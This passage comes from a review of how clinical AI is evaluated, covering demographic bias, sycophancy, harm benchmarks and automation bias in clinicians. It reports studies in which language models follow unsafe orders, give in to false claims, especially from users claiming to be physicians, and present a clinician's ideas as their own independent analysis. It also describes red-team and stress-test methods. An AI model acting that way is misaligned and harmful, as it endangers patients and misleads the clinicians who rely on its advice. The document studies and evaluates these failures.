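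Tests that swap demographic labels on real records suggest that the effect also occurs outside invented cases. Young and Matthews used cases from real emergency visits, and all five models changed more than 5% of their scores. Jia and colleagues report that GPT-4o changed its recommendations in 90% of a supplementary set of real case reports after they altered the demographic labels. These cases are more realistic than exam questions, but the labels are still artificial and no patient's care depended on the answer.

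A model can also fail a counterfactual test but pass a group audit that checks only calibration. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest bias against women in Young and Matthews's counterfactual swaps, but when they compared its scores with actual hospital admissions, its calibration differed by only 0.013 between men and women.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used the method to look for bias in people instead of models. The researchers trained a language model to imitate recorded triage decisions in a large French cohort, then swapped the patients' gender. Young and Matthews cite a result based on more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital, in which the female version of a patient got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often. The French researchers caution that this is evidence about documentation. Conclusions about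 bedside care would first need checks such as having clinicians triage the patients again without knowing their sex.

These tests do not show that newer models are reliably fairer. OpenEvidence was consistent in three of the four areas where Omar and colleagues had found bias in earlier models, but it is a different kind of product from those models. Nemotron-3-Super, one of the newer models, had the highest rate of changed scores of the five in its test. In Jia and colleagues' test, the DeepSeek model that reasons step by step had a lower association score than the standard one (0.32 against 0.47), while the largest Qwen3 model scored higher than the smallest (0.34 against 0.22). The models named in these text tests are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may behave differently.

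### What the remedies achieved

Researchers have tried to reduce these biases by changing the training data, the training method and the prompt. The effects below come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pool three X-ray collections (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues) | Women and younger patients still had the most missed illness | The added data had similar labels |
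| Reweight groups, or penalize features that reveal them (Yang and colleagues, 2024) | Closed a 20-point age gap in missed enlarged hearts | Fairness often did not carry over to new hospitals |
| Name the patient's group in the prompt to CheXzero (Yang and colleagues, 2025) | Less bias for lung opacity and "no finding" | No such improvement for pneumonia |
| Instruct GPT-4o to be fair (Jia and colleagues) | Association score fell by 0.26 | Measured on word associations, not advice |
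| Have GPT-4o review DeepSeek-V3's answers (Jia and colleagues) | Association score fell by 0.47 | Did not work in a quarter of categories |
| Remove name, age and gender from cases given to Gemini-3-Flash (Young and Matthews) | Changed scores fell from 11.7% to 0.5% | Agreement with human triage fell by 2.3% |
| Have five models reason step by step (Young and Matthews) | Changed scores rose in four of the five | Agreement with human triage fell in all five |

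More data should help most when a group is missing from the training set and the new labels are sound. Neither was true for women when the X-ray collections were pooled, because women were already well represented and the new labels were not sound. Training methods that discourage shortcuts are more promising, and researchers have begun to adapt them to newer models. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images improved fairness and made race harder to detect, and *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes training an image-and-text model to rely less on demographic cues.

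A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it. It could set a separate cut-off for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the number of cut-offs grows quickly. Covering every combination of the two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three insurance types in their data would require 180 cut-offs, many based on very few patients. Equalizing both false positive and false negative rates across groups can also require deliberately making the model worse for some of them.

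Prompts are easier to change. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, gave image-and-text models a few worked examples from a balanced mix of patients. This reduced gaps between sexes, races and ethnic groups while keeping accuracy high. Simply instructing a model to be fair is less reliable. In Omar and colleagues' study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF. The improvements in Jia and colleagues' association scores may mean little for patients, since stronger associations were not linked to more biased decisions.

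Removing the patient's identity has the largest measured effect, but partly because of how the test works. Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case are nearly the same text, so any difference in their scores would be mostly due to chance. The drop in Gemini's agreement with human triage, only 2.3%, is more informative. Medication names and the wording of a complaint can still suggest who the patient is, and the average loss may be concentrated in patients for whom age and sex matter. For example, if a case omits that a tired, nauseated patient is a woman of 70, it contains less evidence of a heart attack.

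## Tests of language models given harmful instructions or mistaken advice

Researchers can put an unsafe order, a false claim or a doctor's mistaken diagnosis in the prompt and check whether the model goes along with it. Models often do, even when they have the knowledge to correct the mistake, so this is mainly a problem of misaligned objectives.

### Where a language model's objective comes from

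The developers of the follow-up score set its target once, when they chose a training label. Training on text, training on human approval, the deployer's instructions and the user's request all shape a language model's objective, and any of them can conflict with the patient's interest.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This rewards answers that resemble what people have written, even when that writing is out of date or applies to another country. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Google's Gemini models on cases where guidance had recently changed or where US and international guidance differ. Letting the models search the web raised adherence to the updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points and to the international guidance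 by 4.2, but supplying the right guideline raised adherence much more.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes models that accepted false recommendations as ordinary medical guidance. Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, said models can treat confident medical language as true by default, so an invented recommendation in a discharge note can go undetected.

Training on human ratings can produce sycophancy because, as *Helpful, harmless, honest?* explains, assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful.

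The deployer, the company or hospital that builds the model into a product, then adds instructions and sometimes other text, and its interests may include revenue. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, although an ad contains no information about the patient.

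The user's request comes last, and it may rest on a mistake or ask for something unsafe. A hospital cannot change how a vendor trained a model, but it can often change the model's instructions, so it matters how much those instructions can affect the model's behavior.

### Safety reminders

A Mount Sinai-led study in *Communications Medicine* (September 2026) tested short safety reminders on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the researchers used 601 cases: 501 variants of 50 invented templates and 100 cases from a database of real hospital records. Each prompt contained a clinical instruction, and the model had to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. The reminders encouraged the model to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety.

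Suppose a prompt says that a senior doctor wants Mrs. Dunne to have a full dose of blood thinner now, although her record shows poor kidney function. The harmful choice is to give the dose, and a safe one is to call the doctor or a pharmacist first. A reminder gives the model a reason to check the order rather than obey it, but does not supply the correct dose.

With the reminders, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% of answers overall, and they fell in 19 of the 20 models. Answers sometimes varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt. In 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, all ten answers fell in the same category, but some of the other groups contained both safe and harmful choices. This variation makes a clean test result less reassuring. If a model makes the harmful choice one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss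 it 35% of the time.

Another study in the same journal found less benefit from reminders. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 expert-checked questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation and robustness to problems such as misspellings. Across 16 models, instructions emphasizing safe behavior brought limited and inconsistent improvements. The two results may be compatible, because the Mount Sinai cases always offered a safe action and the reminder came close to describing it. Telling a model to be safe helps it much less with a misspelled drug name or a question about a patient's privacy.

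### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models 50 illogical requests, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. The team had already shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47, and Llama 3 70B refused the most, at 21.

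Refusals rose to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 of 50 for GPT-4o when the prompt told the models that they were allowed to refuse. When it also told them to recall the facts about the drug names, each model refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall instruction works only if the prompt writer can predict which fact the user will get wrong.

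Further training had a more general effect. After training on 300 examples of nonsensical drug requests, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples, up from 12 before. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, so it may have improved partly by becoming more likely to refuse any request.

Those models are now old. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in October 2026, using 1,391 cases and a simulated patient. The patient described the symptoms, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three more turns without adding any clinical information. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, nine models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%) adopted it least often. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers had made up,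 Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, and the older Gemma 3 27B accepted it 50% of the time.

Models rarely adopted the wrong disease a patient suggested, but they sometimes switched to a different diagnosis instead. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations with a patient who proposed a plausible wrong disease, usually to one the patient had not mentioned. Models changed their diagnoses more often for patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease than for most patients who named one. Some of these changes probably did no harm, since many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis may already have been wrong. Still, nothing in the conversation gave the model a medical reason to change.

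Language models may give in to false claims from doctors more often than to those from patients. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, using physician-checked false claims. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and in 7% when the user raised it after the model had already answered correctly. In these later challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. The distilled DeepSeek R1 model gave in to self-described physicians 21% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 0.5% of the time.

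Supplying the correct answer in the model's instructions lowered the rate of giving in to a later challenge only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%. Fake evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim that came with the question, but less likely to accept one raised afterward. In their written reasoning, the models examined the evidence more closely after a first answer, which may explain the difference.

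### Echoing a clinician's reasoning

Doctors who consult a language model often include their own thinking, which can steer the answer even if they don't argue for it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. They gave each configuration three versions of every case: the case alone, the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and the case with a flawed list. The flawed list omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

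The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The flawed list lowered it by 5.4 points on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro. The gain from the expert's list is hard to interpret because the list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could score by copying it.

The models copied the clinician's ideas even though they were instructed to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8% once the models had seen those steps. Lopez and colleagues call this echoing, which means that a model includes the clinician's ideas in an answer it presents as independent. Echoing is harder to notice than ordinary sycophancy, in which the model openly agrees. A doctor may see her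 own idea on the model's list and mistake it for independent support. The model's agreement is not evidence that she is right if it would have repeated whatever she wrote.

Clinicians rated the potential harm of 246 of the flawed next steps. Lopez and colleagues then counted how many of these steps each model repeated over 20 runs per case.

| Potential harm | Steps repeated in at least one run | Steps repeated in more than half the runs |
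|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These figures are averages across the 21 configurations. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. The models did not copy all of these steps from the flawed list. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 31% of the severe steps at least once, but seeing the list barely increased its overlap with the harmful steps, so it would probably have suggested many of them anyway.

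The right-hand column of the table shows what would remain if a hospital ran each question many times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in most answers. This filter removed most of the dangerous recommendations, but also about a fifth of the expert's helpful ones.

A simpler remedy is for the clinician to admit doubt. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's text saying that she was not confident in her reasoning. For GPT-5 without reasoning, the flawed list had cut the share of answers with the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement closed this gap, but it worked less well on the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without any such prompt, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the three prompts the team tried.

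### Letting the model answer first

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" approach, in which the clinician gets the model's diagnosis before entering her own. For example, a junior doctor who thinks Mrs. Dunne has pneumonia would give the model the history and test results, save its list of possible diagnoses, and only then mention pneumonia. This keeps her suspicion from influencing the first list. She has to check the text she pastes in, because a triage note that reads "likely pneumonia" would reveal her suspicion, much as an antibiotic order revealed a clinician's suspicion of sepsis in the first Epic sepsis model.

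A model can still be misled after it has given its own answer. Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician dispute each model's diagnosis after the model had chosen it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Gave up the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
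| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to nearly every argument, so a change gave the clinician almost no useful information. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the valid corrections. Doctors using either model would do better to compare their own reasoning with its first answer than to try to persuade it.

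Letting the model answer first also exposes the doctor to automation bias, because she may anchor on its list of diagnoses. Writing down her own diagnosis before reading the list would keep the two opinions independent, though it would take slightly longer.

### Grading harm as well as accuracy

Accuracy scores count all mistakes equally, and multiple-choice exams don't measure whether a model leaves out necessary advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out a needed one. For a simple urinary infection, recommending opioids would be an error of commission,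 and failing to recommend a suitable antibiotic would be an error of omission.

In results updated in mid-2026, the team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

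Harmful acts were less common but could be serious. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

The count of omissions is probably too high. An AI grader compared each answer with the list of rated actions and often marked a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe, and the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

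Penalizing omissions could encourage padded answers, as summed rubrics did in training. Wu and colleagues checked for this by penalizing very long answers, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Their emphasis on omissions counts against the majority filter from Lopez and colleagues' study, which discarded a fifth of the helpful steps and so could add to omissions, the most common kind of severe error.

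How much a model omits can also depend on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions from 0 to 4, with 4 the most harmful. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while Claude Opus averaged 0. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several emergency scenarios.

Average scores can hide this kind of failure. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios, many with missing, misleading or contradictory details, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

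| Model | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the best averages but failed at least one scenario completely, which the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Feier and colleagues argue that a model's worst score is a better guide to safety than its average, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. But the worst score may come from a single answer out of 690, and the model might answer differently on another run. A hospital would learn more by repeating the failed scenarios than by ranking models on their worst scores.

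GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own. Clinicians reviewed about 10% of them, including all the high-risk ones, and found that GPT-5 overrated answers whose sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. Most of the clinicians' corrections involved suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. This is a reason for caution about *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes replacing physicians with a jury of language models so that harm grading can keep up with new model releases.

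MedGuard's scores support measuring safety separately from medical knowledge. All 16 models did better on conventional medical knowledge than on MedGuard's safety questions, according to UVA Research News. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions scored higher than the average of four models, with large gaps in fairness and resistance to manipulation.

### From failure rates to harm

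Test designers choose prompts that are likely to provoke failures, so a failure rate doesn't measure the share of patients a model would harm. That share also depends on how often such prompts occur in practice and how often clinicians reject the bad answers. Suppose hospitals send a model a million requests, one in 1,000 contains an unsafe instruction, and the model follows 10.1% of those instructions, as in the Mount Sinai study. If clinicians catch three-quarters of the resulting mistakes, about 25 reach patients. If one request in 50 is unsafe and clinicians catch only half the mistakes, about 1,010 reach patients, or 40 times as many.

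Clinicians may be worse at catching a model's sycophantic mistakes than its other mistakes. In a sycophancy test, the false belief comes from the user, and in a hospital the user is often also the person responsible for checking the answer. A doctor who mistakenly thinks a drug is safe is unlikely to object when the model agrees. Patients who consult a chatbot at home may have no clinician to check the answer.

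Some features of the tests could make models look safer than they are. The cases in Lopez and colleagues' study had already been published, so the answers may have been in a model's training data, making it less likely to be misled by the flawed lists. The study's simulated clinicians also wrote short, clear arguments. Real doctors write longer, less orderly messages, which could make a mistaken model even harder to correct.

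## Experiments with clinicians on prepared cases

A model's advice affects a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers measure how often clinicians follow good and bad advice by giving them cases whose answers are already known. In a vignette study, clinicians read written cases and name a diagnosis or a next step. In a reader study, radiologists or other specialists interpret stored images. The researchers compare clinicians who have an AI tool with clinicians who don't, or compare the same clinicians with and without it.

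Suppose researchers show Mrs. Dunne's scan to 100 radiologists and randomly choose 50 of them to also see an AI result that wrongly says there is no clot. If 45 of the radiologists who see only the scan find the clot, and only 30 of those who also see the AI result do, the random assignment lets the researchers attribute about 15 extra misses to the wrong result.

Researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong. With a tool that errs on 3% of cases, a study would need 400 cases to include 12 mistakes. Most experiments therefore use a much higher error rate than a hospital would expect from a good tool.

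### Accepting wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

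| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, though they still got more than half of these images wrong. The drop between the columns probably overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading alone, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column.

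Jabbour and colleagues (2023) also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's output.

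The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Healthcare Dive reports how AI advice changed their accuracy.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.0 |

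The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by nearly four times as much as the standard model increased it. At these rates, a tool that gave biased advice for more than about one patient in five would make clinicians less accurate overall than they would be without it. A tool biased against a smaller group could still improve the hospital's overall accuracy, even though accuracy for patients in that group would fall by the full amount.

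A study of 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses found the same asymmetry. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. For a clinician with a 50% chance of being right, ten times the odds would mean a 91% chance. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check.

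### Explanations and confidence displays

Regulatory guidance has called for AI models to explain their outputs, on the theory that doctors will reject advice when they see bad reasons for it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. They added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows where the model detected something, but not what it detected or why that suggests pneumonia.

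*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that written explanations from language models can help physicians check the reasoning behind a diagnosis. But persuasive text can also make a wrong answer easier to accept. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *AI Consilium* also warns that a model may write a plausible rationale that omits the information that produced its answer.

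Explanations are probably most useful when they contain something the doctor can verify. If a model's explanation is that a patient's kidney function has halved since yesterday, the doctor can check the blood results in seconds. She can check a vaguer explanation, such as "the overall picture suggests a clot", only against her own impression.

Another approach is to warn the doctor when the advice looks unreliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomized trial, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a colored traffic light. Three language models from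 different families supplied the ratings behind the light. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the warned group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is better evidence for a remedy than anything the image explanations produced, probably because the warning came from outside the model that made the mistake. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, in which case the light would turn green and give the doctor another reason to accept bad advice.

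### Leaving good advice unused

Clinicians also fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual references or the references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls these results sobering for supporters of human-AI collaboration.

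The physicians captured about 2 of the 16 points that GPT-4 could have added. Some may have read the right answer and rejected it. Others may never have seen it, because each physician decided what to ask, and a doctor who pastes in the whole case gets a different answer from one who asks for the causes of high calcium. These two failures have different remedies, because knowing when to trust GPT-4 doesn't help a doctor who asked the wrong question. The grading may also have favored GPT-4, because a language model can easily list findings for and against every diagnosis, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may not take the time.

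Later experiments made the advice harder for doctors to miss. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had the clinician and the model assess each case independently, and then the model wrote a comparison of the two assessments. The model gave its opinion first in one version and second in the other. The trial appeared in a journal in 2026. Bokov and colleagues report that both versions improved diagnosis compared with conventional references, but that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. The contrast with Goh and colleagues' trial suggests that some advice went unused there because of how the doctors' work with the AI was set up, although the model and the cases had changed too.

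In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another 2026 experiment, physicians conducted simulated visits with or without an AI assistant. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 65% of 120 visits without the assistant and 75% of 140 visits with it. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis for every eight visits, with a plausible range of about 3 to 23 points.

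Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Its first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist. After reading PULSE's output, five junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses, and each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. PULSE was also wrong in many cases, so following it could not have fixed every error, and the doctors occasionally adopted its mistakes.

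### When the model is better than its reviewer

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 makes it much harder to defend relying on clinicians to catch an AI's errors in difficult diagnoses, as many plans for using AI safely do. The study's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam. It then orders tests, and more if necessary, revising its list of possible diagnoses as it goes.

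MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The system scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, while physicians scored 47%.

Microsoft had announced an earlier version of this result in 2025, in which the AI scored 85.5% and 21 generalist physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, and that 21 was too few for broad conclusions. The *Science* study partly addresses the first objection, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but left them 47 points behind the AI. The physicians still worked alone, and cases this unusual would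 normally go to specialists or a team.

The gap is not specific to Microsoft's system. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report on the study, notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's older o1 model had already outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

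These scores imply that a doctor who overruled the system whenever she disagreed with it would introduce many more errors than she removed. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong and a doctor working alone gets 64 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the doctor would be right on about 6 of the 17 cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong on about 53 of the 83 it gets right. So when only one of them was right, it would be the AI about nine times in ten, or about eight times in ten on the emergency cases. The hardest cases are probably hard for both, in which case the doctor would catch fewer than 6 of the AI's errors.

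Microsoft scored the doctors and the AI separately, so these figures don't show how many of the AI's errors a reviewing doctor would catch. The doctors could have been right on all 17 cases the AI got wrong, though that is unlikely. It can also be easier to reject a wrong diagnosis than to find the right one, since a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the test that rules it out. Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will again compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. A hospital that relies on review as its safeguard would need an experiment in which doctors see the system's actual mistakes mixed with its correct answers.

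### How often teams beat both members

Liu and colleagues, in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analyzed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. They are also at greater risk, since the inexperienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were the most easily misled.

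Research outside medicine supports the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updated that work with many more results, including some from generative AI. Both express differences in standard deviations so that tests with different scoring can be compared.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
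|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working without it. A team that scores 0.35 below its better member would do better, on average, if that member decided alone. Newer AI does not seem to have closed this gap, perhaps because AI has improved faster than people's use of it. Individual results vary so widely that neither average predicts how a particular hospital tool will perform.

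Bokov and colleagues describe two 2026 meta-analyses of language models in medicine, one of them Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. Clinicians with a model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The evidence has a substantial risk of publication bias, so studies with disappointing results may be missing.

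A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool needs to compare doctors with and without it, and the evidence from that comparison is mostly favorable. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this is the relevant comparison for practice, and that contests between AI and doctors can mislead. But a hospital that relies on doctors to make the AI safer also needs to know how the AI performs alone. If the team does worse than the AI alone, the doctors' review is adding more errors than it removes.

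### Who should answer first

In Liu and colleagues' analysis, clinician-AI teams gained more when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they judged the case first, although judging first seems safer because it keeps the clinician's opinion independent of the AI's.

One possible reason is that people defend an opinion once they have stated it. Clinicians who see the advice from the start may accept more of it, whether right or wrong. That would raise their average score as long as the AI is usually right, but lower their accuracy on patients for whom it is usually wrong. An average over all cases cannot distinguish better judgment from greater deference, so experiments should separately report how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice.

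Everett and colleagues' trial found no significant difference between an AI that gave the first opinion and one that gave the second. In both versions, the clinician and the model formed separate opinions, and the clinician then saw a written comparison. This process may matter more than who goes first. When a tool has been well tested on similar patients, Liu and colleagues' result favors showing the advice immediately. When a tool is new, or a hospital has not checked it on its own patients, recording the clinician's opinion first also lets the hospital count later how often the clinician and the tool were each right.

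A computer can also combine people's and models' opinions without anyone changing their mind. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which groups of humans and language models outperformed humans alone and models alone on written diagnostic cases. The groups did well because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Pooling their answers preserves those differences, whereas a doctor who has already read the model's answer may repeat its mistake.

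### Gaps that widen with help

A model that is equally accurate for all groups can still widen gaps in diagnostic accuracy once doctors use it. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which dermatologists and primary care doctors diagnosed skin disease from photographs, with and without AI. With AI, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened among the primary care doctors, even though the AI itself was about equally accurate on both. Li and colleagues describe research of this kind in remote dermatology, in which AI support raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between skin tones.

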